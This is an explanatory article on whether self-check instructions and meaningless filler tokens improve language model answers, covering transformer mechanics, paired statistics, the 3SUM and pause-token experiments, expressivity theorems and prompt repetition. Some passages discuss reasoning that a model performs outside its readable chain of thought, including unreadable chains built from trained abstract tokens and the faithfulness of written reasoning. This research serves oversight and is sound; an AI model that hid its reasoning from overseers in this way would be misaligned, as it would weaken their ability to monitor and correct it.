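# Self-Check Prompts and Filler Tokens: Whether They Improve Language Model Answers

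## What the two tricks are and how they are tested

People add self-checks and filler tokens to prompts in the hope of getting more accurate answers from a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A self-check is any instruction that makes the model review its own answer and keep or revise it. Filler tokens, sometimes called garbage tokens, are text placed before the answer that carries no information about the question, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300.

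Self-checks are standard advice. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, Anthropic suggests adding a line like this to a request:

> Before you finish, verify your answer against [test criteria].

The user replaces the brackets with the criteria a correct answer must meet. OpenAI's prompt guidance includes a similar instruction to check that the work satisfies the request before calling it complete. The hope is that spotting an error in a finished answer is easier than avoiding it while writing.

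A filler prompt looks odder:

> Answer immediately with just the number. What is 4127 times 3865? Filler: 1 2 3 4 5 (and so on to 300). Answer:

The hope is that the model can use the extra positions to work on the multiplication before it has to output a digit. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, an early experiment from 2023, likened this to "more time to think". Filler is unrelated to adversarial strings, which attackers build to break a model's safeguards, or to glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make a model malfunction.

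### From prompt to answer

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so the vector is always the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added so far.

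A layer consists of a small network that works on each position separately and attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with its own key and those of earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions. Because attention can't draw on later positions, the keys and values at a position stay the same however much text follows, and the software stores them for reuse in the KV cache.

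A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token, appends that token to the text, and runs again.

Filler may help because it comes between the question and the answer. Each dot has its own residual stream, and the layers at its position can attend to the question. When the model produces the answer, it can attend to the keys and values those layers stored. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this explanation. Filler placed before the question cannot attend to it, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found no gain from filler there on its tasks. The extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel but add no layers, which limits what they can compute.

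A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Each written step becomes input to the next forward pass, so a result that the model reached in its top layers goes back in at the bottom. Filler tokens, such as dots, don't carry results back in this way. Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A self-check also depends on written text, because the model reads its draft and writes more.

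### Variants of each trick

In most filler experiments, the researcher supplies the filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave the model ten solved problems (few-shot examples), then the real problem followed by a count. The prompt told the model to reply with only the numerical answer. For Claude models, Greenblatt also used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, in this case "Answer:", so that the model has to continue from there. Brauer and colleagues suppressed reasoning in Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, by prefilling an empty thinking section. Without such restrictions, a current model might write a chain of thought, which would make it impossible to tell what the filler contributed. Papers call the restricted condition "no-CoT"; a plainer term is "immediate answer".

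Greenblatt's set-up would need changes to work on the newest Claude models. Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled replies with Claude 4.6, and users cannot switch off thinking in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

The model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 some examples and told it not to reason in words, and it produced its own dots or numbers in 71% of attempts. Scores from only the compliant attempts can mislead if the model complies more often on some problems than on others. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports model-written filler separately because of such selection effects.

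Developers can also train a model to use filler tokens. Goyal and colleagues did this with a special pause token, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses trained abstract tokens in place of readable reasoning. Training changes the model's weights, so a gain from it isn't evidence that adding dots to a prompt helps a model without this training.

Self-checks vary more. The instruction to check may be part of the original prompt, as in Anthropic's example, or come in a second turn after the model has answered. Anthropic describes a common version of the second approach, in which Claude writes a draft, reviews it against criteria and then refines it, all in separate calls. In some methods, the model is prompted directly for a better answer, without a written review. If the model gets no new information at any stage, researchers call the procedure intrinsic self-correction.

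External feedback differs from a self-check because it gives the model new information about its answer. Anthropic describes a script that stops Claude Code, its programming agent, from finishing until a check passes, though the agent may end its turn after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic also describes having a fresh model try to refute the result. A fresh model with no tools is a borderline case of external feedback, since it reads the answer for the first time but adds no new facts.

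### What "works" can mean

Anthropic says the self-check line "catches errors reliably, especially for coding and math", except with Claude Opus 5, which verifies its work without being asked. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research and found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except in tasks unusually well suited to it. The models are years apart, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Anthropic gives no figures with its claim, so readers cannot tell what comparison it made, and the choice of comparison can determine the result.

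The weakest claim is that a model scores higher with the trick than without it. A stronger claim is that the trick beats other ways of using the same amount of computation. Most users, though, need to know whether it beats the way they would normally run the model.

Greenblatt's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much these comparisons can differ. The test was 907 competition maths problems, most of them easy. The model got 45.2% right when it answered immediately, 51.0% with filler (a count to 300 before the answer), and 51.2% when the problem was stated five times. The filler and repetition prompts did not have matching token counts, but filler had no visible advantage over repetition. With 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning the model got 90.6%, so anyone who can turn reasoning on would lose a lot of accuracy by choosing filler. Researchers study filler mainly because it bears on whether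 a model can do work that its written reasoning does not show.

The comparison between a self-check and the bare prompt is easy to get wrong, because the score before the check depends on the quality of the first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues found experiments that gave the model a poor first prompt and a good correction prompt. In *Self-Refine*, a well-known method from 2023, some of the examples for the first answer had the wrong target labels. In several studies of harmful text, experimenters told the model to be harmless only at the correction step. A better first prompt might have produced the same improvement without a check.

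Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies also never compared self-checking with other ways to use the same number of model calls. A self-check that runs as separate steps needs extra calls, which could instead go to self-consistency, a method that samples several answers to the question and takes the majority vote. Without such a comparison, a study can still support the claim that the check improved on the first answer, but not that it was a good use of the extra calls.

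### Detecting small effects

Many of the differences reported in this literature are only a few percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. To address this, researchers can ask the model the same questions with and without the trick and compare the results question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence that the second student is stronger if both took the same exam.

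Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores on a question with and without the trick, and $n$ the number of questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}}$$

An unpaired comparison lacks the covariance term, which is large when the same questions are hard under both prompts. They nearly always are when only a line of the prompt has changed. With right-or-wrong scoring, a question that the model gets right both times or wrong both times contributes a difference of zero, so both the signal and the noise come only from questions whose score changes.

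Pairing makes a considerable difference to Greenblatt's results. If 45.2% and 51.0% on 907 problems are treated as two independent samples, the 5.8-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points and a p-value near 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the trick did nothing.) Greenblatt's paired test gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 million, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.1 points. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and 50 dots raised its accuracy by only 3 points, from 21.1% to 24.1%. With counting filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, and a test comparing the changes in each direction gave a p-value of about 0.0005.

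Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical comparison can detect a difference of 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. A three-point gain on a single run of HumanEval would therefore be weak evidence that a self-check helped.

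Pairing does not prevent the false positives that come from testing many variants and reporting the best one. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler. If none of them had any effect, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore argues for combining pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons. Baherwani and colleagues tested every setting for a task on the same 1,000 problems and gave most weight to effects that recurred across settings.

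### The wording problem

Both tricks change the text of the prompt, which can move scores by itself, so even a solid difference between two prompts may not come from the trick itself. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy differ by up to 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model of the time. Later work, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found that paraphrasing prompts also changes how models rank, and that training models to follow instructions raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

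Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think much of this variation between prompts comes from rigid answer-matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. They ran seven models on 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge each answer by its meaning. With this scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on a set of science questions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Human annotators checked a sample and found that for 73% of questions, the answers under the 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong.

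Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, also used a model as judge and still found that answers changed a great deal. They varied the wording of the question itself while keeping the right answer fixed. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems as originally worded, 99.2% under at least one wording, and only 38.2% under every wording. Even a low failure rate can produce a figure like the last one, since a model that failed each of twenty rewordings independently 5% of the time would get 36% of problems right under all twenty. The two studies are therefore compatible, because average scores can hold fairly steady while individual answers flip in both directions. Thakur and colleagues tested only open models of up to 34 billion parameters, so it is less clear how often answers from the largest current models flip.

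A filler experiment therefore needs a placebo-like control, and Greenblatt ran one in reply to a reader's question. The original prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 that it would get filler to give it extra space to process the problem. When Greenblatt kept that announcement but left out the filler, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the 45.2% with neither. With the filler but no announcement, it was 50.4%. Calling the filler numbers "distractor tokens" gave 51.1%, the same as the standard version in that run. For this model, at least, the gain came from the tokens rather than the announcement. This does not prove that the model used the tokens to compute, because inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns, as Baherwani and colleagues point out.

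Experimenters cannot separate a self-check from its wording in this way, because the trick consists of that wording. They can still try several phrasings of the check or compare it with a plain request to answer again.

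## How meaningless tokens can add computation

### Width without depth

If a prompt has 100 dots between the question and the answer, all 60 layers of a 60-layer model run at each dot and add to that position's residual stream. The dots therefore provide 100 × 60 = 6,000 extra position-by-layer computations. The weights stay the same, but the model can apply them at more positions before it answers.

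Adding dots doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, which stays at 60 because the model has 60 layers. Each layer works only with the vectors that the previous layer produced at the same position and earlier ones, so information moves up a layer each time it moves from one dot to a later one. If the model completes a sum at one dot in layer 20, later dots can use the result from layer 21 onwards and have 40 layers left, but if it completes the sum in layer 60, no other dot can use it.

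Filler dots can help with work that splits into independent pieces, such as checking 66 pairs of numbers for one that adds up to 10. They help little when each step needs the result of the previous one, as in running a long computer program line by line.

Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token is fed back into the model. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) count roughly M × L sequential operations for M written tokens and L layers. For 100 tokens in the 60-layer model, that is again 6,000 operations, but they run one after another instead of in parallel. A choice among 150,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits back into the model, which is enough for a digit or a word but far less than the thousands of numbers in the vector used to choose the token.

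Counting each layer as one step is a simplification. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the layers down into elementary operations on one or two numbers. Attention adds up contributions from all T tokens in the text. Adding them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes about log₂ T rounds, so filler lengthens the chain of operations only slightly. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises that bound by 20, from about 11,500.

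### The 3SUM experiment

By early 2024, tests of commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found that filler tokens did not improve their scores on common benchmarks. Either transformers could not use filler tokens, or these models had never learned to. To find out which, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers from scratch in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024).

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of items, each made up of a few digits. It must decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit place, counting only the last digit of each total. For example, if the items are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

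A list of 12 items has 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so the written solutions in the training data worked through the pairs. For the example above, the pair sums are AB 11, AC 74, AD 28, BC 83, BD 37 and CD 90. Adding B, which is 10, to the CD sum gives zero, so B appears in the solution in place of that sum.

Dots can replace the written sums because no pair sum depends on another. One layer can compute a different pair sum at each dot, and the next can compare every pair sum with the whole list. The position that produces the answer then attends to all the dots and detects any match. This takes three layers, regardless of the number of pairs.

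Pfau and colleagues used a scaled-down version of Meta's Llama with four layers and 34 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million problems, half with written pair sums and half with dots in their place. They trained a separate model to answer immediately, giving it 25 passes through its data instead of five. Both models solved lists of six items. At 12 items, the model with dots still got everything right, while the immediate-answer model's accuracy fell to 66%, close to guessing on this data. The researchers fed in the items as purpose-built vectors instead of ordinary tokens, which made the gap appear on shorter lists than it otherwise would have.

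Extra positions have another use in a second task, where the model has to count the pairs that add up to zero. The digits are scrambled, and only the last token of the problem identifies which of ten scramblings applies, so the model cannot count the pairs as it reads the list. The filler here repeats the scrambled list with dots in between, so each item passes through the layers again after the model has read that last token.

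| Task | Written steps | Filler | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 items | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Scrambled pair count | 95.1% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

The pair-count figures are the best of five runs, and always giving the commonest answer would score 63%.

To check that the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve 14-item lists with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task, which a model can solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

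The model's ability to use the dots depended on its training. When the training data had only dots and no written pair sums, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed at about 71% across three random starts, no better than when the model answered immediately. A single yes or no at the end gives the model little information about how to divide the work among 184 identical tokens. Written pair sums provide a target at every position, which researchers call dense supervision. Presumably, a model that has learned to compute a particular sum at a particular position can still do so when a dot appears there instead.

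The written steps also had to be independent of each other. Pfau and colleagues tried a solution closer to how a person might work, which first finds the triples whose first digits add up to zero and then checks the other digits of those triples. Each check depends on an earlier result, so the model cannot apply the method with a row of dots in place of the steps. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these solutions and dots gained nothing from the dots. The model in the ninth run scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

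Most written reasoning is dependent in this way, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that the models of the time would benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues later measured a small gain from dots on sums of two recalled numbers, even though Pfau and colleagues had expected integer addition to be too simple to show a benefit in large models.

### Pause tokens in pretraining and fine-tuning

The 3SUM models learned a single puzzle, but Goyal and colleagues had earlier trained general language models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with filler. They added a new "pause" token, whose vector the model learns like any other. During pretraining on 200 billion tokens of web text, they inserted this token at random places so that pauses made up a tenth of each sequence. The model read the pauses but was not trained to predict them. During fine-tuning on a task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between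 the question and the answer.

With pauses at both stages, the larger model beat its ordinary counterpart on eight of nine tasks, and the smaller one did so on six. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, a test where answers are phrases from a supplied passage. The gain was 8 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

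When the larger model trained with pauses only in fine-tuning, it improved on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and got worse on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining makes a model settle on an answer without using the extra positions. Pauses in pretraining alone clearly helped on two tasks, so part of the benefit on those tasks comes from better representations and not from extra computation before the answer. Ordinary full stops had no effect on a model that had never trained with pauses.

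The reported scores are the better of the 10-pause and 50-pause results for each task, which slightly favors the pause models. More pauses weren't always better. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest with 10 pauses and fell back to the ordinary model's level with 50.

*Thinking Without Words* includes a newer test of pauses introduced only in fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, down from 82.4% before it. But the original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem and the pause version used 142, so the drop may come from losing the written working rather than from the pauses.

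### What the theorems prove

Pfau and colleagues showed that one small model failed to learn long lists without dots, which leaves open whether any transformer of that depth could solve them. Theorists approach such questions by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, which determines how long the circuit takes to run when its gates work in parallel. The classes below group problems by the circuits that can solve them. In every circuit class, the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n (as a fixed power of n), and each gate may have any number of inputs.

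| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Is there a 1 anywhere in a string of bits? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| TCᵈ | TC⁰-style circuits whose depth may grow as (log n)ᵈ | Is there a route between two points in a network? (d = 1) |
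| NC | Circuits from any of the TCᵈ classes | What is the determinant of a matrix? |
| P | An ordinary step-by-step program with a polynomial number of steps | What does a given circuit output? |

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that these transformers cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, but it was an open question whether padding let them solve every problem in it.

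The proof works with logical formulas. The formula for 3SUM, for example, is "there is an item i, an item j and an item k that add up to zero." With n items, there are n³ ways to fill in i, j and k, and the construction assigns one blank token to each. The model tests each combination at its own token. To evaluate each "there is", it uses attention to average the results across tokens that differ only in that phrase's variable, then checks whether the average is above zero. It evaluates a phrase such as "for most pairs" the same way, but with a threshold of one half. Each layer evaluates one more part of the formula, so the number of layers needed depends on the formula and not on n.

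A formula with k variables needs nᵏ tokens for n items, so three variables and 100 items require a million tokens. Some problems can be solved with fewer tokens. For example, the 3SUM models used only about n² dots.

With padding alone, the model can only solve problems in TC⁰. If it also repeats a block of its layers about (log n)ᵈ times, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. Padding thus corresponds to making a circuit wider, and repeating layers to making it deeper. A chain of thought of polynomial length lets the model solve the problems in P, which theorists expect to be larger than NC, but the model must produce those tokens one at a time.

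In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) simulate a circuit directly, using each pause token to represent one gate or one wire. One transformer layer copies the gates' inputs to the wire tokens and the next combines them at the gate tokens, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. If the model stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, pause tokens let it solve every problem in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, they let it solve every problem in TC⁰.

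London and Kanade prove the strict increase in their title only for the fixed-bit case. Without pauses, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can imitate the transformer, and some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits than that. This argument allows a separately designed model for each input length. If a single procedure has to generate all the models, they need more than polynomially many pauses to prove a gain, and the proof covers only a fixed depth. They cannot prove a gain with growing precision because the known limits on small TC⁰ circuits are too weak. They also prove, again for fixed bits, that for any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even with polynomially many pauses.

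Proofs of this kind depend on idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume that attention goes entirely to the best-matching positions, while real attention spreads over all positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough padding, the type of attention doesn't change what the model can compute. Nor does the width of its vectors, as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Numerical precision and depth still affect what the model can compute.

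The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, so an ordinary trained model may get no benefit from a row of dots. London and Kanade trained two-layer models to tell whether a string had an odd number of 1s. When they trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance, with or without pauses. They had to label the pause tokens too, so that the model learned at the tenth pause, for example, whether the string contained at least ten 1s. With these hints, the pause model did well on long strings. The model without pauses, which had hints suited to its own layout, did no better than chance by the time strings reached 100 bits.

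The constructions also rely on carefully designed weights and positions. In London and Kanade's proof, the vectors that mark each token's position contain the circuit's wiring diagram. An ordinary model has no such diagram and must divide the work among identical dots using what it learned from text. The theorems also concern inputs whose length grows without limit, so they cannot be used to predict whether 100 dots will help a particular model on a particular question. Greenblatt's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 benefited from a count to 300 is empirical and does not follow from the theorems.

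### Trained abstract tokens

In 2026, researchers trained existing models to use tokens without a readable meaning. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) describes the method closest to plain filler. It appends fixed "memory blocks" to the question, each with two special tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The model reads all the blocks in one forward pass, so they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

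Training has two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next step of a written solution after each block. A mask keeps it from attending to the other written steps, so it has to work out what it needs in the blocks. This is dense supervision again, but for ordinary maths problems. In the second stage, the model predicts the final answer after every block. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

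| Model | Immediate answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

The blocks added almost no delay. Llama-3.2-1B took 16 milliseconds to start its answer with them, the same as when it answered immediately, compared with 420 milliseconds with written reasoning. But the blocks trailed written reasoning by 7 points in the 1B model and by 18 in the 3B model.

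It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the blocks. The immediate-answer models learned only from questions and answers, while the memory-block models also learned from written solutions. After the second stage, the 1B model's accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes. If the extra width produced most of the gain, one would expect accuracy to vary more with the amount of width. Aichberger and Hochreiter interpret the stable accuracy as robustness, and they do find that later blocks correct more answers than they make wrong. A better comparison would be a model with the same step-by-step training but no blocks at test time.

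In *Thinking Without Words*, by contrast, the model generates the abstract tokens itself. IBM researchers added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary and let the model write up to 128 of them before its response. Generating them one after another adds depth as well as width to the computation, as written reasoning does.

The new tokens start with random vectors, and the researchers used written solutions to make them useful. They first trained the model on sequences containing the question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. When producing the answer, the model could attend to the abstract tokens but not to the written solution, so anything useful in the solution had to pass through the abstract tokens. The model was then trained to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, the researchers applied reinforcement learning. Without the earlier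 training, reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B at 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below where it started.

With the full recipe, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8%, using 144 tokens per problem. A version trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671. Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the score by about 8 points, so their order carries information, unlike the order of identical dots. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the abstract version scored 24.4% and the verbal one 25.6%, but the abstract version used 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of those could have been abstract, so the model probably still did much of its reasoning in words.

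Because abstract tokens feed back into the model, they also allow much longer chains of computation that nobody can read. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the longest chain that does not pass through text rooted in human language. Ordinary written tokens interrupt such a chain, even if reinforcement learning has made them hard to follow, but abstract tokens don't because they didn't acquire a meaning in pretraining. In the 60-layer model, 128 abstract tokens would allow an unreadable chain about 7,700 layers long, compared with 60 layers for dots or memory blocks.

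## Whether filler in a prompt improves answers

### The first tests

Researchers first tried filler to learn why written reasoning helps. A chain of thought records useful intermediate results, but its extra tokens also let the model do more computation before answering, and that alone might explain the better scores. If so, the written steps could be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answers.

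In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether filler improves answers, using a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a dialogue assistant. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, then replaced the reasoning with a row of ellipses. They lengthened the row five tokens at a time, from zero to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any test. It fell slightly on OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, perhaps because the model had seen little text of this kind in training.

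The extra positions therefore could not explain why a chain of thought helped this model. The experiment is weaker evidence about filler in general, because most of the tests left little room for extra computation to help. Written reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points on only one of the eight tests, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, where it rose from 28% to 43%. On the easiest set of science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning.

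In the 2023 experiment at Redwood Research, the researcher likened filler to more time to think and had the models write it themselves before answering, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing on maths tasks and often got the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number when counting to 20. The older GPT-3 models gained nothing on a range of reasoning puzzles, even when measured more finely by the probability they gave to the correct answer. GPT-4 was the one exception, gaining about ten points on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and the gain persisted when the prompt was changed. It gained nothing on number sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors showed no clear trend.

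One reader offered an explanation other than extra computation. Fine-tuning GPT-4 as a chatbot may have made it worse at maths, and a strange run of text may push it back towards the original model's behavior. GPT-4's score on a calculus exam had dropped by nine points with fine-tuning, but nobody settled which explanation was right. Two years later, GPT-4 got 16.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems right without filler and 16.9% with it, but those problems were harder than GSM8K's, and Greenblatt supplied the filler instead of asking the model to write it.

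### Competition maths and arithmetic

By December 2025, when Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models were far stronger, and it was hard to find problems they had not memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known maths sets without any working, and it did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests memorisation. Greenblatt therefore assembled the 907 competition problems from less familiar sources. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a tournament held after the model's training data ended. On this set, accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder, as one would expect if the model was solving them rather than recalling the answers.

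With the problem stated five times in the prompt and no written working, Opus 4.5 correctly found that police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs in 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3 × 1). Under the same conditions, it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight.

The second set consists of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems, though some of the experiments used only 600. Each combines six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, as in this example:

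`(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`

The double slash means division rounded down. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and finally 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result, and only 77 − (−56) can be computed independently. This makes such problems a poor choice for demonstrating parallel computation.

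Greenblatt drew the ten solved examples in each prompt from the same set as the problem. The filler was a count up to 300 for the competition problems and up to 100 for the arithmetic. The table shows the results for five models, along with their results when the prompt instead stated the problem five times for the competition set and ten times for the arithmetic.

| Model | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeated | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeated |
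|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 35.0% | 36.7% | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained about twice as much on arithmetic as on the competition problems, and both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. Greenblatt tested 17 models with filler on the competition set, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.003. Five models meet that threshold, including the first four in the table. With repetition, eight of the same 17 meet it. Several of the others, mostly older or smaller models, showed no measurable gain.

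The type of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. On the competition set, it scored 51% with the count to 300, 50% with a series of ellipses and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text). The model was therefore not using the numbers in the count as a table of digits to calculate with. Greenblatt's control showed that the announcement in the prompt did not explain the gain either.

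It is less clear whether the filler helped with anything besides arithmetic. The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that help with arithmetic alone would produce the same results. Filler also raised scores on word problems where the arithmetic would be the easy part for a person. But for a model that answers without writing out its working, the arithmetic may be harder than the idea behind the problem, so help with arithmetic could explain those gains too.

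### A second copy of the question

Repeating the question did at least as well as filler in most of these comparisons, and much better for GPT-5.2. On arithmetic, ten copies of the problem raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%, while the 1.2-point rise with filler was well within chance. A second copy adds positions just as filler does, so it should provide any benefit that comes from extra positions. It also lets the model process the question again with the whole question already in context.

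The order of a prompt matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before the question, so the vectors it computes at the names can't depend on the question. If the prompt then repeats the list and the question, each name in the second copy can draw on the first copy of the question.

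Something similar can happen in a maths problem. In one of Greenblatt's problems, a bag contains red and blue marbles, and the chance of drawing two reds equals the chance of drawing two blues. The model can infer that the colours are equal in number only when it reaches the second probability, at the end of the problem. A reader of the post suggested that if the problem is repeated, the model can make this inference from the first word of the second copy. Nobody has checked whether Opus 4.5 uses repetition in this way.

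In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks. They sent each prompt twice to seven models in common use early that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge and maths, along with two tasks of their own design: finding the 25th name in a list, and finding the name that stands between two given names. For the multiple-choice tests, they also tried putting the answer options before the question.

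Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none, counting a difference as a win or loss if its p-value was below 0.1. That threshold is loose, but if repetition had no effect, about seven comparisons would pass it by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses. The two custom tasks account for 14 of the comparisons, so repetition won at least 33 of the 56 on standard tests.

The pattern of gains fits the explanation about reading order. Repetition helped more when the answer options came first, so that the model had to process them before the question, than when the question came first. On the search for the 25th name, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. A third copy of the prompt often brought another large gain on both custom tasks.

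As a control, Leviathan and colleagues also padded each prompt with filler, using full stops to match the length of the repeated version. They told the model to ignore the full stops and found no improvement. This conflicts less with Greenblatt's results than it seems to. Greenblatt tested three of the same models with filler. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing measurable, while DeepSeek V3 gained about two points on the competition problems and nothing significant on arithmetic.

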